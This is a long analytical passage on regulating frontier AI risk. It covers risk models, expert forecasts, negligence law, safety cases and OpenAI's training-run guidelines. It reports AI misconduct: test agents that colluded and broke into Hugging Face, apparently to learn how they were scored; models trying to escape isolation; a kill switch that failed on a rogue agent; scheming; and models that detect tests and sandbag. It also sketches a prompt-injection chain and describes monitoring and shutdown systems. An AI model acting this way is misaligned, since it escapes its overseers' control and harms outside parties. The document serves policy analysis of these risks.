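The researchers had limited data for estimating the number of gangs. LockBit, a large criminal organisation, had about 190 affiliates, the people or crews who carry out attacks with its software. Using figures like this, the researchers assumed that there were 700 affiliates worldwide, including 200 skilled gangs. They estimated that 80 of those gangs attack companies of the right size, 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and about 10 of the 32 get in by exploiting a software flaw. Some of these fractions come from industry surveys and others are assumptions.

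Attempts are even harder to count because criminals do not publish their failures. The researchers estimated 150 attempts per year from the gang's working hours, 350 from known successes, and 400 from how often a gang needs to be paid to stay motivated. They settled on 200. They also found a published figure of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 attempts for each criminal. They suspected such figures count every phishing email or automated scan as an attack.

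The result did pass one useful check. Extended to all ransomware criminals, the model implies about $600 million in ransoms per year, compared with the $813 million that the company Chainalysis reported for 2024. Nobody can make a comparable check on a model of an engineered pandemic or an AI system escaping control, because neither has happened.

The uncertainty was much larger once the researchers added AI. For gangs with the best AI systems of late 2025, the estimated annual damage from this one type of attack ranged from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, excluding the most extreme 5% at each end. If the AI could solve every task in the two tests, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. Both ranges include $500 million, so a regulator who set that as the limit could not tell from either one whether the damage would exceed it.

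Those ranges come from simulated experts. The researchers approached 43 human experts and recruited nine, who assessed only the small-company ransomware scenario. To cover more scenarios, the team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity specialists. The two groups gave similar probabilities for the ransomware scenario, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total damage, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

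In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI reduces the damage. This was partly because they thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the most expensive outcomes from the average. Murray and colleagues treat the results as illustrations and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

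A developer could not use these models to prove compliance even if the ranges were narrower. The researchers assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, so the estimates don't account for the developer's safeguards. They also left out the response by defenders, who could use AI too. And the models estimate average damage, whereas checking compliance with a limit on catastrophes requires the probability of an extreme event. An average of about $102 million a year could come from 128 attacks a year costing $0.8 million each, or from one $10 billion attack a century.

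### Looking for more hazards

A detailed model of one attack may leave out a worse one. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose covering many more hazards in less detail. In their method, assessors work through a structured list of a system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its means of acting on the world and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they imagine the system's highest plausible level, hold everything else constant and look for harms that would become possible.

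The assessors then write each harm as a chain of events. For example, an attacker might plant hidden instructions in an outside document that a company's AI assistant can read. The assistant retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions and sends the attacker confidential data. Assessors also work backwards from a harm to its possible causes, which may reveal chains they missed.

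Team members rate the severity of each harm on a six-level scale. They choose a band for its likelihood because the evidence is too weak for a single figure. If they disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and revise their ratings. A spreadsheet combines the ratings into a report card and records the evidence and assumptions behind them. It was still in early user testing in 2025.

Broad bands express weak evidence honestly, but they make a limit harder to apply. Suppose assessors place each of ten hazards in a band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year. If the hazards are separate, their total could range from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Wisakanto and colleagues also have teams choose the highest reasonable estimates to avoid understating the danger. This is sensible for a warning, but the total of these cautious estimates could exceed a limit when the actual risk does not.

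Researchers also cannot yet divide a large AI model into components with known functions and failure rates, as engineers can with a reactor. An AI system might also complete its task in a way its developers did not foresee. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

### What experts' percentages are worth

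Both approaches depend on expert judgement wherever data are missing. Murray and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range.

The researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as people aware of their own uncertainty might. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some adjusted their ranges to reflect disagreement and others hardly did. Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the group was right. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the starting figure for attackers without it, which suggests that the expert overlooked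 the starting figure.

Estimates of the overall probability of AI catastrophe vary greatly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control AI, the median was 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader event that includes it, so the answers must depend partly on the wording or on who received each question.

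In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Spread evenly over the period, these estimates amount to annual risks of about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000. The lower one is almost 5,000 times Russell's proposed limit. However, both estimates cover all future AI, which may be much more dangerous than today's models.

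Nobody has a track record in forecasting AI catastrophes, and acquiring one would take a very long time. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. If the decade passes without one, the first forecaster gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%. Someone who trusted them equally at the start should now favour the second by only 53 to 47.

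Forecasts about AI progress can be checked sooner, and both superforecasters and AI specialists underestimated it in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. The institute's follow-up found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk, so a regulator can't identify the right estimate of catastrophe by picking the people who have forecast best so far. The underestimates of progress are a reason not to rely on the low figures for risk, although they do not prove that forecasters underestimate danger, since better AI could also improve safety.

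### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a developer nevertheless produces a careful calculation that the annual chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 million. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that the calculation is not the whole risk, because its reasoning might be flawed. The overall probability is

$$P(C) = P(S)\,P(C \mid S) + P(F)\,P(C \mid F),$$

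where $C$ is a catastrophe, $S$ means that the reasoning is sound and $F$ means that it is flawed. If the chance of a serious flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the risk would be 1 in 100 per year if there were one, then

$$P(C) \approx \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000} + \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \approx \frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

The overall risk is about 1,000 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the calculation more precise would not help unless it also made a mistake less likely.

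A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is optimistic for a new kind of argument. In 1954, American physicists expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. The actual figure was 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. Checking their arithmetic would not have revealed this error.

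The result also depends on how dangerous AI would be if the argument failed, because a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed.

| Annual risk if the reasoning is flawed | Overall annual risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 17 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91 million |

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% over ten years corresponds roughly to the first row, and the superforecasters' estimate to the second. In both cases, the developer would exceed a limit of 1 in 100 million even though the calculation appears to meet it. Only someone who already thinks AI is very safe can ignore the possibility that the calculation is flawed. A flaw could also mean that the calculation *overstated* the risk, but in absolute terms the true risk can be only slightly lower than 1 in 100 million, whereas it could be far higher.

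The same objection is weaker against aviation's estimate of one in a billion, because airliners have flown enough hours for their accident record to limit how wrong the calculations can be. A developer without such a record could offer a second argument for safety. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk in that case is 1 in 100, the overall risk would be 1 in 50 million, much closer to the limit.

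Independent arguments that an AI system is safe are hard to find. For example, a test of dangerous capabilities and a test of safeguards may both rely on the assumption that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this assumption is false, adding more arguments that rely on it does not reduce that chance.

### An incident the models left out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim appeared to be learning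 how the test was scored.

The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it shows how a risk assessment can be incomplete. In Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios, published seven months earlier, the attackers are always people using AI as a tool, never a developer's own agents attacking another company. The omission is reasonable in a study of misuse, but a regulator who added up the nine results would have given this event a probability of zero. The researchers acknowledge that entirely new AI threats would need a different method.

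Wisakanto and colleagues came closer, with a list of hazards that includes harmful coordination between AI systems and safeguards that people or systems get around. An assessor using the list could have thought of something like the Hugging Face attack, but naming a broad category is much easier than foreseeing a particular chain of events or estimating its probability. The attack also began during a test, when developers are still collecting the evidence they would use to estimate the risk. Many analysts would have started their event trees later, with a model's public release.

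Analysts can now include in their risk models the possibility that an agent attacks outsiders during a test, as nuclear analysts learned to include a single flood disabling several reactors. This improves the next assessment but doesn't show how many other kinds of failure are missing. The Good-Turing method gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind, based on the share of past events that were the only ones of their kind. If 8 of the first 20 serious AI incidents were each unique, that chance would be about 40%. The method doesn't predict how severe the new incident would be, and it works only if companies report their incidents. But a developer whose incidents kept falling outside its event trees would have little basis for claiming that the trees covered everything down to 1 in 100 million.

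## What must a developer show under a reasonable-effort standard, and is it enough?

A developer that cannot prove its model meets a risk limit of 1 in 100 million can still show what precautions it took. Under a reasonable-effort standard, a court or regulator would judge that record, much of which outsiders can check. The court or regulator would also have to decide whether the precautions were enough. That is easy for cheap precautions but takes a rough estimate of the risk for expensive ones, so the standard reduces the measurement problem without removing it.

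### How courts judge effort

The best-known American test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, ran into a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could have called for help in time to save the barge. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of the precaution ($B$), the probability of an accident ($P$) and the size of the loss ($L$). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

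$$B < P \times L.$$

The cost of a precaution has to be compared with only the part of the risk that the precaution removes. Suppose an attendant costs \$20 a day, and an unattended barge worth \$50,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sinking each day. If the attendant would prevent every sinking, he would save \$50 a day on average, so the owner should pay for him. But if he would prevent only a quarter of the sinkings, he would save \$12.50 a day, and the owner could reasonably do without him.

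Hand did not expect judges to do this arithmetic. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) he wrote that the cost of precautions was the only one of the three quantities that anyone could ever estimate, and often not even that. He thought the probability could be estimated in theory, but that the necessary statistics were never available. Courts mostly use the formula to organise a judgement. This works tolerably well for barge accidents because people have seen many of them, but nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes.

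Hand had already dealt with careless industries in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio weather reports had warned of the storm, and other tugs that received them took shelter. The two tugs had no working receivers, and only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with them. Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

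A frontier developer therefore couldn't excuse itself merely by showing that its rivals also left their models unmonitored. But radios were cheap and already on sale, and the tugs that reached shelter showed that radios worked. Some AI precautions are similar, such as keeping tamper-proof records of a model's actions. However, nobody sells a reliable method of giving a model the aims its developer intended. A court couldn't fault a company for failing to buy such a method, but it could fault the company for releasing a model without one.

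Negligence law also has a serious weakness as a defence against catastrophe, because courts normally act after someone has been harmed. At \$10 million per life, a million deaths would mean \$10 trillion in damages, far more than any AI company could pay. A company that weighs the cost of precautions against what it could lose in court will therefore spend too little on them. A regulator can avoid this problem by applying the test before release and, as in British law, requiring the company to prove that it did enough.

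### The evidence a developer could offer

Test results are the most obvious evidence, and they are more convincing when a developer acts on them. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of deception and of staying within what users had authorised. Zvi Mowshowitz relays the company's explanation in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. An inspector could ask to see the tests behind such a decision, and ask how hard the testers tried to provoke bad behaviour and whether the developer released any earlier model despite its failing the same tests.

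A developer can also show the safeguards around a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. OpenAI's strongest models regularly try to break out or to contact agents they should be isolated from. A regulator can infer little from failed escape attempts about the probability of a successful one, but it can at least check that the attempts were serious and that engineers closed the gaps they revealed.

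Monitoring records show whether people would notice when safeguards fail. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. An inspector can compare these targets with the actual times. But violations the system misses produce no alert, so the developer would also have to plant test violations and count how many the system catches.

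Incident response is easier to test because a developer can hold drills. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has a control room that can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a command. But someone has to give the command, and under the monitoring targets an agent could keep working for an hour after the system first raised a concern. Emergency controls can also fail. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who formerly led safety transparency at OpenAI, cites a recent incident in which a "kill switch" did not stop a rogue agent.

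Outside reviewers can test all this evidence if the developer gives them access. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, established how many agents took part and what they appeared to be trying to do, but it took place after the attack. Reviewers can only be useful before a release if the developer explains why its evidence supports the conclusion that the model is safe enough.

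### How to build a safety case and attack it

A safety case is meant to provide that explanation. Marie Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts and sketch an example for a chatbot:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff |
| Objective | The annual chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people is below 1 in 10 million |
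| Argument | The model is not capable enough to cause such an event |
| Evidence | Capability tests, reports from outside testers and expert judgement about which abilities are dangerous |

The objective in this example is a numerical target, so the developer would again face the problem of demonstrating a very small probability. A safety case can state its objective in words instead, but Buhl and colleagues insist that the objective must be about the outcome. If the case relies on the developer having followed its own framework or the industry's best practice, it must also show why following them makes the model safe enough. This is more than the auditors in Illinois will have to assess.

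A developer divides its main claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. Suppose the claim is that a model can't help a novice make a dangerous virus. The developer might argue that experts have identified the steps at which novices fail, that its tests cover those steps, that the model performed as well as it could on them, and that users won't be able to make it much more capable. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues addresses the last point with a margin for a year of better prompting and tools, and for some further training. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

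A critic can attack each of these claims. A virologist might know another way to make the virus that avoids the hardest step, or the model might have recognised the test and concealed what it could do. If either objection succeeds, the main claim loses its support. The critic doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous, because a safety case assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. There are no settled rules yet for challenging safety cases in this way. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for developers to agree on norms for evaluating frontier models and red-teaming their safety cases, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

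Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers use the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York, points to a published template that links evidence directly to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", without an argument for why the evidence is sufficient. A reassuring test result might mean that the model is weak or that the test was too hard for any model, and a developer needs an argument to rule out the second explanation.

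Their broader objection is that developers usually start AI safety cases when the model is finished. Aircraft engineers do test engines by firing birds at them, but their case that an engine is safe rests mainly on decisions they made throughout its design. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, for instance by recording whether they considered removing dangerous biology from the training data, and what they did about the risk that remained. This would provide better evidence of effort than tests on a finished model, but not necessarily better evidence of safety. Engineers understand how a stronger fan blade protects an engine much better than AI developers understand how a change to the training data affects a model.

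*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the traditional way of building a safety case suits AI badly. Engineers start with a specification and show that the system meets it, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. There may also be no correct answer against which to judge the model's behaviour, so developers argue that it is no worse than an existing system or a human, and the strength of that argument depends on the comparison they choose. If a company builds a product on another developer's model, the supplier may also change the model after the company has finished its safety case.

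Lee and colleagues respond with templates that developers can update as they learn more. Their worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, where a mistake would waste public money, so it can't show whether the templates would help prevent a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that even in older industries there is little empirical research on whether safety cases improve safety, although most practitioners think they do.

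### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Requiring the documentation during training is sensible because the Hugging Face attack began during a test, before any decision about release.

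The most useful part of the guidelines is the procedure for disagreement. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must write a dissenting report that identifies weaknesses in the safety case and independently assesses the risk. The training team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, training stops automatically.

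The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should set thresholds that block further progress and track whether models recognise tests. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

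Mowshowitz thinks the full list would be a great improvement but still wouldn't be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system. He worries that a method that depends on listing the remaining risks may miss some. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This would help a regulator a great deal, because blocked attempts are much more common than attempts that cause harm, and they show how heavily a developer depends on its last line of defence.

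The leaders who can veto a run all work for the company that wants to complete it. The guidelines give auditors enough access to check the safety case, but auditors who can only report weaknesses have less power than British nuclear inspectors, who can refuse permission.

### Does ALARP avoid the problem of unlimited severity?

Feakins and colleagues offer another argument for a duty of effort. Extinction seems infinitely severe, which makes even a negligible chance of it intolerable. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a company might release its model with some risk remaining once the cost of any further precaution was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

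ALARP helps because the regulator only has to decide whether the company should take another precaution, not whether an infinite risk is tolerable. But that decision still depends on what the precaution would achieve. If extinction is infinitely bad, then reducing its probability by one in a trillion is infinitely valuable, and no finite cost can be disproportionate. The company would have to take every possible precaution, including not releasing the model, so ALARP would prohibit every model with any chance of causing extinction.

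The argument works only if the regulator gives the harm a finite value or judges precautions by an established standard of good practice. Frontier AI has hardly any established practice, so consider a finite harm. Suppose a safeguard halves the annual probability that a model causes a million deaths. If the probability is 1 in 10,000 to begin with, the safeguard prevents on average

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 50 \text{ deaths per year.}$$

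If it is 1 in 100 million, the same safeguard prevents 0.005 deaths per year. The table uses a value of \$10 million per death and the disproportion factor of ten from HSE's chemical plant example.

| Starting probability per year | Deaths prevented per year | Value | Most the developer would have to spend per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | \$500 million | \$5 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.005 | \$50,000 | \$500,000 |

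The justified spending differs by a factor of 10,000 between the two probability estimates, although the safeguard and the harm are the same. If the safeguard costs \$50 million a year, the developer must adopt it under the higher estimate but can refuse under the lower one, where the cost is a thousand times the benefit. Judging whether the developer's effort is reasonable therefore requires an estimate of the same probability that testing and risk models could not establish.

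However, the estimate can be much rougher than a risk limit would require. A \$100,000 safeguard is worth buying at either probability, and a \$20 billion safeguard isn't worth buying even at the higher one, so the regulator needs the estimate only for safeguards that cost between \$500,000 and \$5 billion. Even for those, it only needs to know whether the risk is above or below the level at which the safeguard breaks even.

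Monitoring is a realistic example. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's system adds an estimated 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors, so a developer that spends \$1 billion a year on that computing would pay \$200 million for monitoring. If monitoring halves the probability of a million deaths, the developer must adopt it when the starting probability is above about 1 in 250,000. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction alone averages 1 in 20,000 per year, or 1 in 120,000 for each developer if six share the risk equally. That estimate covers future AI as well as today's, but it suggests a developer would need a good reason not to adopt monitoring.

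The regulator must also estimate how much the safeguard helps. If monitoring removed only 1% of the risk, the break-even point would rise to 1 in 5,000. Developers can partly measure this by planting violations and counting how many the monitors catch, although violations that lead to a catastrophe may be harder to detect than the planted ones. Even so, this is easier than proving that the remaining risk is below 1 in 100 million.

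### When the whole industry is careless

A duty of effort may require very little if courts and regulators define reasonable care by what AI companies already do. Robinson says that frontier developers work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than the nuclear and aviation industries. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three policies then in existence included tests for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting development. But the companies had said only that they intended to explore outside oversight, so a developer without any outside review would have met the custom of the time.

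*The T.J. Hooper* is a good answer to this objection when at least one company has shown that a better precaution is practical. Now that OpenAI has automatic pauses and a fast shutdown system, a rival would struggle to argue that they are impossible. It is a weaker answer when every company has neglected the same problem, because the judge would have no example to cite. A regulator with its own engineers could look to other industries, as Robinson recommends, or pay for research into safeguards that no company has a commercial reason to develop.

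### When effort depends on competitors

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause pledge shows how competition can weaken a commitment. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). A company in a close race would therefore have no commitment to pause, even though the pressure to cut corners is greatest then.

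Hand's formula can support such a change if a court applies it to one company at a time. Suppose a pause would cost \$3 billion and prevent a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths. Preventing that risk is worth \$1 billion, and a disproportion factor of ten would justify spending up to \$10 billion, so the company should pause. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway. The pause then prevents only a tenth of the expected deaths, the justified spending falls to \$1 billion, and the company may continue. The rival can make the same calculation. If a regulator could make both companies pause, the justified spending would be the full \$10 billion, which exceeds their combined cost of \$6 billion, so both should pause.

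Companies do sometimes stop alone, even when it puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026. It later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which Anthropic says was unrelated to any safety incidents. These pauses suggest that a company can drop a formal pledge and still act cautiously. But a company gives up much less by pausing for weeks than by halting indefinitely, so the pauses are weak evidence of what either company would do if its safeguards stayed inadequate for a year.

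### The case for commitments that companies can revise

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, offers the best defence of letting companies change their commitments. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he proposes that a developer promise which safeguards it will have in place if a model reaches a given capability threshold. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer should delay.

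Karnofsky wants companies to make these promises before the science of testing has matured, and to improve them with experience. Consensus on the right thresholds could take years, and dangerous models might arrive sooner. A company may also refuse to commit to anything if it expects to be unable to revise its first guess. A conditional promise requires little of a company if the danger never appears, so people who disagree about the size of the risk can still support it.

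Some evidence suggests that the approach works. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological and other weapons. The decision did not require calculating the probability of an attack. Without a commitment made in advance, Anthropic would have had to choose its safeguards when they were most likely to delay a product.

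The dropped pause pledge shows the drawback of the same flexibility. A company can revise a threshold because it has learned that the old one was wrong or because the old one has become inconvenient, and outsiders may be unable to tell which. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, which is a reason to scrutinise his argument but not to dismiss it. His case for starting early is strong, but it does not require that the company alone approve the revisions. A regulator could allow changes that new evidence supports and refuse those that respond only to a competitor.

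### When the paperwork replaces the work

In September 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recently completed safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people responsible for the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. About 40% of the hazards were still open when the contractor handed over the safety case.

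Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues recount a related concern about AI from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence because writing a case for safety can distort their reasoning. A team that must conclude its system is "safe enough" before it can continue training will tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, including evidence that the system is unsafe.

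OpenAI's dissenting reports are a reasonable precaution against this bias, but they depend on employees who feel free to disagree. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, including a former co-leader of its safety-case programme, wrote an open letter to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak openly and unsure how far they may work with outside experts. They acknowledge that other accounts are circulating. Whoever is right about the dismissals, a dissenting report is worth little if its author expects to be fired for it. A regulator should therefore interview the dissenters as well as read their reports.

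### When full effort still leaves a large risk

A developer might do everything anyone knows how to do to make a model safe and still have a dangerous model. Feakins and colleagues mention research by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research in which a training technique reduced scheming (covertly pursuing unintended aims) from over 10% to under 1%. That result is impressive and is good evidence of effort. But if 1% of real tasks involved scheming, a model performing a million tasks a day would scheme 10,000 times a day.

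Effort-based rules often leave unclear whether a developer may deploy a dangerous model when even the best available safeguards are weak. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that the company will not deploy a highly capable model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the model's risks. This could mean that the risk is small enough or that OpenAI has made it as small as it can. With weak safeguards, a dangerous model could meet the second condition but not the first.

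A reasonable-effort standard can partly solve this problem by counting withholding a model as a precaution. Suppose that withholding a model would cost \$10 billion a year and remove all its risk of causing a million deaths. With the same value per life and a disproportion factor of ten, the developer would have to withhold the model if the annual risk were above 1 in 10,000. The duty would then work like a risk limit, even though nobody had set one explicitly.

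But this implied limit depends on how much money the model makes. If withholding the model would cost \$100 billion, the developer could release it at an annual risk of up to 1 in 1,000, and the public would face ten times the danger because the product was more profitable. British regulators avoid this by setting upper limits on tolerable risk. An AI regulator could add such a limit to a duty of effort, but developers would then have to show that their models' risk is below it.

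## What should a rule do when the number cannot be demonstrated?

When a developer can't demonstrate the number a regulator asks for, the regulator can refuse permission or accept reasonable precautions instead. It can also combine a number with a duty of effort, so that an uncertain estimate affects which precautions the developer must take but doesn't decide the case alone. Combined rules work best when evidence is poor, but only if somebody outside the developer has the skill to question its estimates.

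### One developer under three rules

Suppose a developer called Tarn wants to release a model. Tarn has run a million realistic test conversations, and experts found no reply that would seriously help anyone build a weapon. Fifty outside testers attacked the model's safeguards for a month. Two got through, and Tarn closed the gaps they found. In trials with a harmless substitute for weapon-making, novices using the model completed each step 45% of the time on average.

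Tarn's analysts then estimated the annual chance that the model helps somebody kill 1,000 or more people. Their estimates range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, with a middle value of about 1 in 300,000. The regulator's number is 1 in 100,000, which is HSE's limit for industrial sites made stricter in proportion to the number of deaths.

If that number is a risk limit, Tarn's right to release the model depends on which part of the range counts. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to lie in each tenfold part of the range. The average risk is then

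$$\frac{1/10{,}000 - 1/10{,}000{,}000}{\ln 1{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{69{,}000}.$$

| Figure that counts | Annual risk | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 1 in 10 million | 100 times lower |
| Middle | About 1 in 300,000 | 3 times lower |
| Average | About 1 in 70,000 | 1.4 times higher |
| Top of the range | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times higher |

The average is well above the middle of the range because the dangerous end contributes most to it. If the law requires a risk below 1 in 100,000 without specifying which figure to use, Tarn will argue for the middle and the regulator for the average or the top.

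The effect of the burden of proof depends on how much proof the law requires. On the same assumption, there is a one in three chance that the true risk exceeds the limit. If the law requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, Tarn wins even if it bears the burden. If the law requires 95% confidence, whichever side bears the burden loses, because neither Tarn nor the regulator could prove its case to that standard.

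A regulator enforcing the limit can also challenge the estimate. It might ask whether the fifty testers were as skilled as a real attacker, or whether the model detected the trials and underperformed. If one of the probabilities Tarn multiplied could be ten times higher than it assumed, the top of the range rises to 1 in 1,000.

If 1 in 100,000 is only a safety goal, Tarn may release the model as long as it has followed the regulator's specific requirements. The regulator can't stop the release by pointing to the top of the range. But it can look for a requirement that Tarn missed, such as repeating the month of attacks after closing the two gaps. It can also use the estimate as a reason to demand better safeguards from every developer.

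Under a reasonable-effort duty, the regulator looks for a precaution that Tarn left out. Suppose Tarn has no staff investigating alerts at night, and adding a night shift would cost \$400,000 a year and halve the risk of an attack that kills 1,000 people. If each death is valued at \$10 million and the disproportion factor is ten, Tarn should spend up to about \$720,000 if the risk equals the average of its range, but less than \$170,000 if it equals the middle. Tarn and the regulator would therefore have the same argument over which figure to use. They could avoid it if other developers already had night shifts, because the regulator could then treat night shifts as good practice.

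### Refuse until the developer proves its case

Some people would keep Tarn's model off the market. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, expects that requiring developers to prove safety before release would push them into research on making AI predictable and controllable. On this view, a company's inability to show that its model is safe is important evidence about the model, and the regulator should act on it.

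*Taking control* applies the same reasoning to development. It criticises company policies that add safeguards once tests reveal a dangerous capability, because they let a developer continue until somebody finds the danger. An opinion article published by Common Dreams in October 2026 adds that nobody could compensate the victims of a large enough AI catastrophe. Its author therefore wants a federal licence before release and a power to pause training regardless of any computing contract.

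The main objection is that a test nobody can pass amounts to a ban. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought the US government had created such a test in June 2026. An executive order had set up what officials called voluntary testing, and the government then restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the officials, knew what a model had to do to qualify. He predicted that officials would refuse every request until somebody wrote a standard.

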